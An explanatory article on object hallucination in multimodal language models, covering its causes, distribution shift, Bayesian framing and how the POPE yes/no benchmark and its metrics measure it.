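# Object hallucination in multimodal language models and its relation to robustness under distribution shift

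## What are object hallucination and distribution shift?

Object hallucination is an error in which a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, describes an image as containing an object that is absent from it. For example, a model asked to describe a photograph of a table laid with bowls, spoons and food might produce a fluent paragraph that includes a bottle, even though the photograph shows none. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar case, in which the invented objects are a "meat bowl", a "bottle", a "beverage" and a "condiment". All four are plausible at a meal, so a reader who cannot see the photograph has little reason to doubt them.

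Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Researchers usually test for object hallucination on clear photographs of everyday scenes, which resemble the training data, but users also supply blurred snapshots, odd scenes and satellite images. Several methods make models more robust to such differences. These methods might also make models name fewer objects that are not in the image, but this needs to be tested. The tests must distinguish a higher score on every kind of image from a smaller drop in score when the images change, because a single accuracy figure combines the two.

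### How a multimodal language model works

Most openly published models of this kind have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA-v1.5, which researchers often test in studies of hallucination, has this design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its encoder is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions on the web. Its projector is a small two-layer neural network, and its language model is Vicuna v1.5, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters. The encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 square patches and produces one vector for each.

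The original LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, had an even simpler projector, a single matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the vectors it produces and $W$ a matrix of learned numbers. The resulting vectors $H_v$ have the same length as the vectors that stand for words, so the language model can process them alongside the words of the question. For an answer $X_a$ made of $L$ tokens, the model computes the probability

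$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

Each token $x_i$ depends on the image, the question $X_q$ and the tokens already written. The model writes "bottle" when these together make the word likely. No later step compares the finished sentence with the image.

The developers first train only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, so that it produces vectors the language model can use. For LLaVA-v1.5, this stage used 558,000 pairs of images and captions. They then train the projector and the language model together on images accompanied by an instruction and a desired answer, which is called visual instruction tuning. The encoder stays frozen.

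Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the instruction data for the original LLaVA. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it captions of each photograph and a list of the objects in it with their coordinates. GPT-4 then wrote questions and answers in the tone of someone looking at the picture. This produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 exercises in reasoning about a scene. LLaVA-v1.5 includes them in its mixture of 665,000 examples, along with existing sets of questions about images, exercises in reading text, descriptions of image regions and text-only chats.

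*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes other designs, including InstructBLIP, which uses learned query vectors to extract information from the encoder, and Fuyu-8B, which has no separate encoder and passes image patches to the language model through a single linear layer. LLaVA-v1.5 has stayed in use because its data are public and training takes about a day on eight A100 processors. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) still includes it because its training is reproducible. However, it is a small model from 2023, and results obtained on it may not hold for the commercial systems of 2026.

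### What counts as object hallucination

The study of this error began with systems that write one-sentence captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One captioning system described her as sitting on a bench, although there was no bench in the photograph.

The definition covers only whether an object is present. Suppose the laid table holds two white bowls, with a spoon beside one of them. If the model mentions a bottle, it has hallucinated an object. Calling the bowls blue would be an attribute error, reporting three bowls would be a count error, and placing the spoon inside a bowl would be a relation error. None of these is an object hallucination, because the kinds of object named are all present. If the model denies that there is a spoon, it has missed an object, which lowers its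 accuracy but is not a hallucination.

Researchers have paid less attention to missed objects. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that a caption is a summary and need not list everything, and they cite evidence that human judges value correctness over specific detail. But they also cite a study of visually impaired people whose preferences between correctness and coverage varied. A model that names no objects never hallucinates, so a low hallucination rate means little without knowing how much the model leaves out.

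Papers also differ in which errors they count as object hallucination. Bai and colleagues use the term for errors of category, attribute and relation, and place counting under attributes. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) puts an object's number and location at the object level, along with its type. Calling a cat a dog is hard to classify. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as an attribute error, although under the existence definition the output contains one absent dog and misses one cat. Li and colleagues consider only existence, and *GLSim* (2025) mostly does the same because good benchmarks for locating the other errors in free text are lacking. A hallucination rate from one paper can therefore include mistakes that another paper leaves out.

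### MS-COCO and familiar images

To decide that an object is absent, a tester needs a reliable record of what the image contains. Many studies use the labels in MS-COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014). The researchers searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for a single object tends to return neat portraits of it. The average image contains 3.5 labelled types of object and 7.7 individual objects. The researchers planned 91 types but released labels for only 80, which include bottles but leave out plates because of confusion with bowls. A test built on these labels can therefore detect when a model reports a bottle that isn't there, but it cannot check whether a reported plate is real.

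Even within the 80 types, a missing label does not guarantee that the object is absent. Eight workers checked each image, and Lin and colleagues estimate that this finds over 99% of the object types present, but they also report that dedicated experts often disagreed about whether an object was there. Labels can also be narrower than the words people use in captions. For example, the labels cover only dining tables, while caption writers also call a coffee table a "table". Rohrbach and colleagues therefore combined the labels with human captions, and found that using either source alone made hallucination look more common than it was.

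MS-COCO is familiar data for many multimodal language models because so much of their instruction data comes from it. The original LLaVA data consists of 158,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote about COCO photographs, and other parts of the LLaVA-v1.5 mixture, such as the question set VQAv2, reuse COCO images. Li and colleagues observe that the instruction sets of the models they tested mostly build on MS-COCO. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a yes/no test about objects in COCO photographs, as data from the training distribution. "Familiar" here means that the model has trained on similar scenes and a similar range of objects, though the individual test photographs can still be new to it. For commercial models whose developers do not publish their training data, we can only guess which data is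 familiar.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A corruption changes the quality of an image but not the objects in it. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used 38 corruptions, including motion blur, simulated snow and JPEG compression, to test classifiers, which are models that assign an image to one of a fixed set of categories. Corruptions suit experiments because every corrupted image has an undamaged original with the same correct answer. If the photograph of the laid table has no bottle in it, a foggy copy has none either, so the fog accounts for any change in the model's answer. This stops working when the corruption is too severe, because enough fog hides the objects and then a person could not answer reliably either.

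Sharp images of familiar objects can also differ from the training data if the objects appear in unusual combinations. Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems on a split of MS-COCO that keeps the object pairs in test captions out of the training captions. They trained each system separately on each split, so the training images changed along with the test images. TopDown hallucinated an object in 8.4% of captions on the usual split and 11.3% on this one. Two other systems also got worse. Neural Baby Talk improved, from 7.4% to 6.2%, but its built-in object detector had access to images from the harder split during training, and the researchers do not consider that comparison entirely fair.

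A new domain is a different type of image, such as a satellite picture or a medical scan. *RSHallu* (2026) defines nonexistent objects in remote sensing images much as they are defined for ordinary photographs, but it treats relation errors differently. The term "object" fits medical images less well. One example in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* is a model's report of inflammation in a normal medical image, and inflammation is an object only in a loose sense.

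Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images, for example by corrupting them, and natural if it comes from unmodified images, such as real photographs of unusual scenes or new domains. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Multimodal language models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a method that helps with blur will also help with satellite images.

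### Two meanings of "detection"

Oh and colleagues use "object hallucination detection" for tests such as POPE, in which a model answers questions about photographs, such as whether there is a bottle in the image. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Missing an object lowers accuracy as much as hallucinating one, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model hallucinates less.

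A hallucination detector is a separate procedure that examines a model's output and flags objects likely to be absent from the image. *HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that computes 74 numerical features from a model's internal states and its text, then scores pieces of the description as correct or as errors of category, attribute or relation. Improving such a detector makes errors in the description easier to find but does not change the description. The paper also uses the term "distribution shifts", to mean changes between the layers inside a model rather than blurred or unfamiliar images.

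### Loss under shift and effective robustness

Loss under shift is the score on clean data minus the score on shifted data. Suppose a model answers 86% of yes/no questions correctly on clean photographs and 78% on blurred copies, a loss of 8 points. Training method A raises these figures to 89% and 81%. Its developers can truthfully report a gain of three points on blurred images, yet the loss is still 8 points. The model has become better at the task in general, and blur costs it as much as before. Method B leaves the clean score at 86% and lifts the blurred score to 81%, which cuts the loss to 5 points. Someone who looks only at the blurred images finds 81% in both cases and cannot tell the two methods apart. (For an error rate the subtraction runs the other way: TopDown's loss on unfamiliar pairs of objects was 2.9 points.)

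Taori and colleagues gave this distinction its established form, which they call effective robustness. Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so the researchers first worked out how much better to expect. They plotted the clean and shifted accuracies of 78 standard classifiers and fitted a trend, $\beta$, that gives the expected shifted accuracy for any clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is what it achieves beyond that:

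$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on clean data and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on shifted data. Alongside it they define relative robustness, the plain change in shifted accuracy when one applies a method to a model. A useful method, in their view, should make both positive.

The difference from loss under shift appears when the trend is steep. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point on clean images comes with 1.5 extra points on blurred ones. The figures below are also invented and include a method C that lowers both scores.

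| | Clean | Blurred | Loss under shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86 | 78 | 8 | 0 | n/a |
| Method A | 89 | 81 | 8 | −1.5 | +3 |
| Method B | 86 | 81 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Method C | 80 | 76 | 4 | +7 | −2 |

Method A loses only 8 points, but an ordinary model with the same clean score of 89 would have scored 82.5 on blurred images, so A falls below the trend. Method C has the smallest loss and the highest effective robustness, but ordinary training is still preferable because it gives better answers on both kinds of image. Real methods can behave like C. Taori and colleagues examined classifiers trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause errors. On a test with neighbouring video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, while those based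 on ResNet-50, a standard design, had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

Estimating the trend requires testing many ordinary models under the same conditions. Taori and colleagues tested 78, whereas Oh and colleagues apply their training method to three multimodal language models. With so few models, the practical choice is to compute the loss under shift and interpret it alongside the clean and shifted scores.

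## Why do models name objects that are not in the image?

Researchers have proposed four main causes: the frequency of certain objects in the training data, instruction data that names absent objects, weak evidence from the image, and the language model's tendency to predict objects typical of a scene. These causes overlap. A model describing a photograph of a laid table may mention a fork that is not there, both because forks often appear with tables in its training data and because the photograph shows little of what lies beside a bowl.

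### Common objects and their usual companions

Li and colleagues suspected that models hallucinate the objects they have met most often. They had four models (mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4) describe MS-COCO photographs, and ranked the 80 labelled types of object by how often each appears in MS-COCO. They then computed a hit ratio:

$$\mathrm{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{Hit}@k(i)}{\mathrm{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

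Here $n$ is the number of images, $\mathrm{Hallucinated}(i)$ is the number of objects the model invents for image $i$, and $\mathrm{Hit}@k(i)$ is how many of those belong to the $k$ most common types. If a description invents four objects and two of them are in the top ten, that image contributes 0.5. (The fraction has no value when a description invents nothing, so the average only makes sense over images with at least one invented object.)

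The ten most common object types accounted for about half of the hallucinated objects, with the ratio ranging from 0.42 for MultiModal-GPT to 0.55 for mPLUG-Owl. Ten types are an eighth of the list, so a model that picked absent objects at random would have a ratio of about 0.125 or less. It could be less because common objects are more often in the image, where they cannot be hallucinated.

A second version of the ratio is based on images that contain a particular object, with other object types ranked by how often they appear with it. For dining tables, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten highest-ranked types. The range was 52% to 59% for chairs and 60% to 76% for cars.

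These are correlations, and the second result is not independent of the first, because the two rankings probably share many objects. Cups and chairs, for example, are common both in general and around tables. Objects that are common in MS-COCO are also likely to be common in the web text used to train the language model, so the hit ratio shows which objects models invent but not which stage of training is responsible. Training the same model on data with different object frequencies would be a better test. The experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues with unfamiliar pairs of objects came close to this, and most of their captioning systems got worse.

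*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts the words of a description by how much they depend on the image. In descriptions of 500 COCO photographs, hallucinations were more frequent in and around words that hardly depended on the image, and they often involved commonly paired objects. In the paper's experiments, training a model to put more weight on the words that do depend on the image improved its recognition of real objects but also increased hallucination.

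### Instruction data written without seeing the image

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's instruction data without seeing the photographs, so it could easily add likely details that were not in them, and a model trained on this data learns to do the same. Even an accurate description may teach the model to guess. If the list of objects given to GPT-4 includes a spoon too small for the vision encoder to represent, the trained model can only learn to name the spoon from its surroundings.

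Li and colleagues proposed this explanation after comparing LLaVA with InstructBLIP, whose instruction data come from existing public datasets. When asked for short captions, LLaVA named an absent object in 32.7% of them and InstructBLIP in 3.7%. But LLaVA's captions were more than seven times as long, which gave it more opportunities for mistakes. Length does not fully explain the differences between models, because with a differently worded request MiniGPT-4 wrote longer captions than LLaVA and named absent objects in half as many. The models also differ in their encoders and projectors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instruction data.

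*HalluciDoctor* (2023) provides a better test by changing only the instruction data. Models trained on its most heavily revised version of the LLaVA data scored between 2.6 and 10.7 points higher than models trained on the original. This is good evidence that the data matter, although a revision can change more than the number of invented objects.

Instruction data can also cause hallucination through what they leave out. A model trained on few questions whose correct answer is "there isn't one" may not learn to give that answer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that the existing datasets it compared contained only positive instructions, so its own dataset added instructions about objects that are not in the image. Similarly, *THRONE* (2024) placed a list of present and absent objects before each LLaVA training example, choosing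 the absent ones mainly from pairs that often occur together. This improved free descriptions but left results on POPE about the same, so a change to the training data that helps in one kind of task may do little in another.

### What the image representation leaves unclear

If the vectors that reach the language model do not distinguish a bowl from some other round, pale thing, it cannot recover the difference.

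*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers examined the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens to produce the next one. The attention weights indicate which image patches the model draws on most. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer and returns the word that the vector most resembles. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the patches it attended to decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not decode to a phone.

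They then masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. In some cases the invented object disappeared, which they call visual uncertainty. In others it remained and the attention moved elsewhere. They attribute these cases to the context, as when a model reports a microwave in a kitchen that has none. Across 500 COCO photographs, the invented object disappeared about twice as often as it remained.

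*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports a similar effect. In one image, setting only three image tokens to zero stopped the model from hallucinating an apple and an orange. Many hallucinations seem to depend on something in the picture rather than coming from the language model alone.

The two-to-one ratio is uncertain because masking changes the picture, and a new description can leave out the object simply because it covers different things. The two categories also overlap. A vague round patch could be a bowl, a hat or a lampshade, and the model presumably says "bowl" because the scene is a meal, so both the weak evidence and the context contribute to the error. The experiment also doesn't show whether the encoder failed to capture the detail or the language model failed to use it.

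### Fading attention in long descriptions

Visual evidence can also lose influence as the model writes. Attention weights add up to one, so each new word can reduce the image's share. If LLaVA-v1.5 divided its attention evenly between its 576 image tokens and 24 tokens of instruction, the image would receive 96%, falling to 72% after 200 tokens of description. Real models do not divide attention evenly, but the image's share still tends to fall as the text grows.

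*IKOD* (2025) found that, across eight models, hallucinated objects appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in a caption than real ones, and attention to the image was 0.1% to 9.7% lower for hallucinated objects. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) found the same pattern using a measure of how much each word depends on the image relative to the text. The difference in position is clear, but a 0.1% difference in attention is negligible, so fading attention cannot explain much of the hallucination in at least one model.

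Findings on attention also depend on which layers a study examines. *AdaIAT* (2026) analysed 10,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which about 30% of the words for objects were hallucinated. In the layers it shows, 5 to 18, real objects typically received 1 to 1.5 times as much image attention as hallucinated ones. Wang and colleagues studied the same model and found no systematic difference in layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is strongest. Both results can be correct, since they cover different layers, but together they make it hard to maintain that models hallucinate simply because they attend too little to the image. The remedy in *AdaIAT* is to increase attention to the text already written, on the grounds that this text carries condensed information from the image.

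Errors might also come late for other reasons. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a description and found that later sentences then contained fewer of them. One invented object apparently makes others more likely, as when a mention of a fork makes a knife a plausible next object. A description may also begin with the obvious objects and reach the doubtful ones only at the end. None of this applies to a model that answers a yes/no question with its first word, because it has not yet written any text that could distract it. A method that restores attention late in a long description may therefore do little for such questions.

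### The language model's prior

The prior is the answer a model would give based on the question, the context and its training statistics, without evidence from the image about the object. Objects that are common or often appear together in the training data are one source, and the wording of the question is another. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to measure how much the prior contributes to errors.

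In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to erase one of two objects that often occur together in real photographs, then asked models about the missing object. When the ball was erased from a photograph of a boy with an open baseball glove, one model still described a ball with red stitching, slightly compressed by the impact of a bat. Across 1,595 such images, accuracy without step-by-step reasoning ranged from 29.3% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B to 64.5% for Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct. These figures include leading questions and open short-answer questions, so they are not directly comparable with results from a plain yes/no test.

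The researchers then had a language model sort the errors made during step-by-step reasoning. It attributed 34.8% to the general scene, 33.2% to an activity (as with the baseball) and 26.9% to completing a whole from its parts, such as wheels under a skateboard. However, the researchers had told it that expectations about co-occurring objects caused the errors and asked only which type was involved, so it could not give another cause, such as a misread shadow. The percentages describe which expectations fit the errors, but they cannot establish that expectation caused 95% of them. The benchmark also erases only objects from common pairs, so it allows no comparison with unusual objects erased in the same way.

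In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary the prior and the visual evidence separately. They generated 124 scenes, each of which contains one object that is unusual for the setting and lacks one that is typical. To vary the prior, they keep the image fixed and put increasingly confident false claims in the question. For the unusual object, these range from "I suspect" to "I am certain" that it is not in the image. To vary the evidence, they ask a neutral question about the unusual object and show the whole scene, then the part around the object, then the object alone.

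They summarise the results in two scores. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the percentage of present objects that the model misses in the two closer views. PriorRobust is 100 minus an average error rate over the four levels of pressure, where errors include both denying present objects and hallucinating absent ones.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
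| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP and GPT-5.2 recognise an object in close-up about equally well, so poor close-up recognition can't explain why false claims in the question mislead InstructBLIP far more. The results in the table also suggest that recent commercial systems have less of this problem, although larger models within a family are not always harder to mislead.

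Both scores are narrower than their names suggest. PerceptionAbility counts only missed objects, so it does not measure whether better evidence would stop a model from hallucinating. The "prior" in PriorRobust is mostly a claim by the user, so a low score may reflect a tendency to agree with people more than an expectation about what kitchens contain. PriorRobust also includes the neutral question, so a model that makes many errors from the start can score badly without being swayed at all. It therefore measures overall performance under pressure rather than the loss that pressure causes.

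Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, give a reason to doubt that the prior is always to blame. They asked three models about colours, materials and states that objects did not have, such as whether a denim jacket is leather. They estimated the prior by asking the same question with a plain grey image. How strongly a model favoured "yes" on the grey image barely predicted its errors on the real one, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.18 (1 would be a perfect match). They report correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for what they call the visual signal, but that signal is the model's entire preference for "yes" over "no" on the photograph, which is the same thing as its answer, so a strong match is inevitable. The weak result for the grey image is more informative, but it may not carry over to objects. A grey image also removes the scene, which is where much of the prior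 about an object such as a fork would come from.

### Combining the causes in one formula

Bayes' rule offers a simple way to combine expectation and evidence:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{image, context})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{image, context})}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{context})}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{present, context})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{absent, context})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

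The prior odds measure how likely the object is before one considers the evidence about it in the image. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable such an image would be if the object were present than if it were absent. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the object is absent, and a ratio of 1 means that the image gives no evidence either way. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to attributes, but in logarithmic form, so the two terms are added.

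Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork on a table that has none. If four out of five similar tables have a fork, the prior odds of a fork are 4 to 1. In a clear photograph, the empty place beside the bowl is strong evidence that there is no fork, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 1/50. The posterior odds are then 4/50, a probability of about 7%, and the model answers "no". If the photograph is blurred so that a fork would be hard to see anyway, the likelihood ratio rises to, say, 1/3. The posterior odds become 4/3, a probability of about 57%, and the model answers "yes", even though the image is still evidence against a fork.

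Expected and unexpected objects should behave differently. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Object and image | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of presence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent fork, clear | 4 to 1 | 1/50 | 7% | no |
| Absent fork, blurred | 4 to 1 | 1/3 | 57% | yes (hallucination) |
| Absent hair drier, blurred | 1 to 20 | 1/3 | 2% | no |
| Present hair drier, clear | 1 to 20 | 50 | 71% | yes |
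| Present hair drier, blurred | 1 to 20 | 3 | 13% | no (missed object) |

The same loss of evidence makes the model hallucinate the fork and miss the hair drier. In the formula, the prior odds depend on how common an object is, which objects it usually appears with, and whether the question is leading. Poor image representations and fading attention move the likelihood ratio towards 1. Instruction data can affect both terms by making certain objects seem more likely and teaching the model to name things it cannot see. The formula suggests that remedies could either preserve more evidence from the image or weaken the prior. Contrastive decoding attempts the latter by comparing the model's output with its output for a degraded image.

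If a model gives a 57% probability that there is a fork on the table, answering "yes" is not unreasonable. If that probability is right, most tables that look like this do have a fork. The best answer would be that the picture is too blurred to tell, but a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" does not allow it.

### Evidence for and against the formula

The formula is a model of behaviour. Nobody has shown that these networks compute the two factors separately and multiply them.

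Some results from *DO-Bench* fit the formula well. Wang and colleagues tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of the four levels of pressure and the three views of the present object. Stronger false claims made the models miss more objects in every view, and closer views made them miss fewer at every level of pressure. In most of the models, the curves for the three views were roughly parallel, approximately as expected if evidence and prior contribute independently. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the curves converged near 100%, where there is no room for further errors. The experiment covered only missed objects, so it does not test the half of the formula that concerns hallucination.

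The formula would clearly fail if blurring an image produced as many false reports of hair driers as of forks, or if context had an equally strong effect however clear the image was. Because it is easy to adjust the formula's numbers afterwards to fit such results, a fair test has to estimate the prior separately and then predict the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this with a grey image, but for attributes the prior they measured predicted very little.

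The masking experiment also raises doubt about whether context and visual evidence act independently. In the errors that Wang and colleagues attribute to context, the patches the model attended to decoded to the objects that were in the image, yet the model named an absent one. It had the visual information available but did not use it. A strong prior might have outweighed good evidence, or the context might determine how much of the evidence reaches the answer, in which case the two factors are not independent.

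A result in *ReactBench* supports the same conclusion. Some of its questions begin with a reminder, such as that skateboards typically have wheels. Models answered 69.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 57.8% of the direct questions, even though the reminders ought to raise the prior odds and cause more errors. Zhou and colleagues, who designed the reminders to mislead, suggest that the reminders made the models more vigilant. If so, a sentence of context can change how a model uses the image as well as its prior odds.

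## How do yes/no questions test for object hallucination?

POPE, the yes/no test that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, has become a standard way to measure object hallucination. Each question is about a single object, so the answers are easy to mark and nobody has to search a paragraph for object names.

### The questions in POPE

Li and colleagues randomly picked 500 photographs with more than three labelled objects from the MS-COCO validation set. For each photograph, they wrote six questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for three questions about objects among the photograph's labels, and "no" for three about objects not among its labels.

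The test has three versions, which differ in how the researchers chose the absent objects. In the random setting, they drew them at random from all the object types missing from the photograph. In the popular setting, they took the three missing types that are most common in the whole dataset. In the adversarial setting, they took the three missing types that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of a laid table, the random questions might be about a zebra, a surfboard and a hair drier, and the adversarial ones about a fork, a knife and a cup. "Adversarial" here means only that the questions are difficult, since the researchers don't alter the image to deceive the model.

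Each setting has 3,000 questions, for a total of 9,000. However, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that all three settings use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects. The 9,000 questions therefore include only 1,500 different ones about present objects, each counted three times. This repetition is useful because when a model's score drops from the random setting to the adversarial one, questions about absent objects must account for almost all of the drop.

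Some papers use a larger version of POPE. Li and colleagues showed that an automatic segmentation tool, SEEM, could label images that nobody had annotated, and they built further questions on two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. *Mask What Matters* (2026) therefore describes POPE as a set of 27,000 questions. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Even on the same MS-COCO photographs, MiniGPT-4's F1 score (defined below) in the adversarial setting was 71.37 with the human labels and 62.70 with SEEM's, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to SEEM's finer segmentation.

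### From answers to scores

Every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a "yes" about a present object, and a false negative (FN) is a "no" about a present object, which is a missed object. A false positive (FP) is a "yes" about an absent object, which is a hallucination, and a true negative (TN) is a "no" about an absent object. The usual measures combine these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{yes rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

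$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model finds. Li and colleagues use F1 as their main measure. F1 leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for correctly saying that an object is absent.

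The false positive rate measures hallucination most directly, but many tables of results omit it. Fortunately, it is easy to recover. When half of the questions concern present objects, accuracy is the average of recall and (100% − false positive rate), and the yes rate is the average of recall and the false positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{yes rate} - \text{accuracy} + 50\%$$

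*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) does report this information for POPEv2, a later test in the same format. It gives the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, and the difference between the yes rate and 50%.

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets all 1,500 questions about present objects right and all 1,500 about absent objects wrong. Its accuracy and precision are both 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A model that always answers "no" also has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is zero, although it never hallucinates. A model that hardly uses the image can therefore get an F1 in the high sixties, which may seem mediocre but passable.

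For example, in 2023 the original LLaVA had an accuracy of 50.77%, an F1 of 66.98% and a yes rate of 99.1% in the adversarial setting. These percentages correspond to 2,973 "yes" answers and 27 "no" answers, and 25 of the "no" answers were correct. LLaVA answered 23 more questions correctly than it would have by always saying "yes". Its false positive rate was 98.3%, so it hallucinated nearly every absent object it was asked about.

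MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial settings. InstructBLIP did best of the five models Li and colleagues tested, but its accuracy fell from 88.73% in the random setting to 81.37% in the popular one and 74.37% in the adversarial one. Its recall stayed at about 93% to 94%, while its false positive rate rose from 16% to 31% and then 45%. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to hallucinate common objects and objects that often appear with those in the picture.

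### Sensitivity and response bias

A model can do badly on POPE because it cannot tell present objects from absent ones, or because it is biased toward answering "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint stimuli, can separate these two causes.

The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the object is present, and that the model answers "yes" when this amount exceeds a threshold. Present objects usually produce more evidence than absent ones, but the two distributions overlap, so the model answers "yes" for some absent objects and "no" for some present ones. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also correct detections, as *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains for human observers.

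Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres, and it measures response bias. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, one can calculate the two from recall, $H$, and the false positive rate, $F$. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

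$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. A negative $c$ means the model is biased towards answering "yes". When $c$ is zero, a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to an accuracy of 50%, a $d'$ of 1 to 69%, and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). That paper uses the same method for questions about whether two photographs show the same animal.

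If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, $z$ is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by replacing each rate $x/n$ with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$. The table below applies this correction to the 2023 adversarial results. Its last three columns follow from the percentages Li and colleagues published.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Yes rate | False positive rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
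| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 | 98 | 0.4 | −2.3 |
| LLaVA | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 | 98 | 0.8 | −2.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 | 45 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

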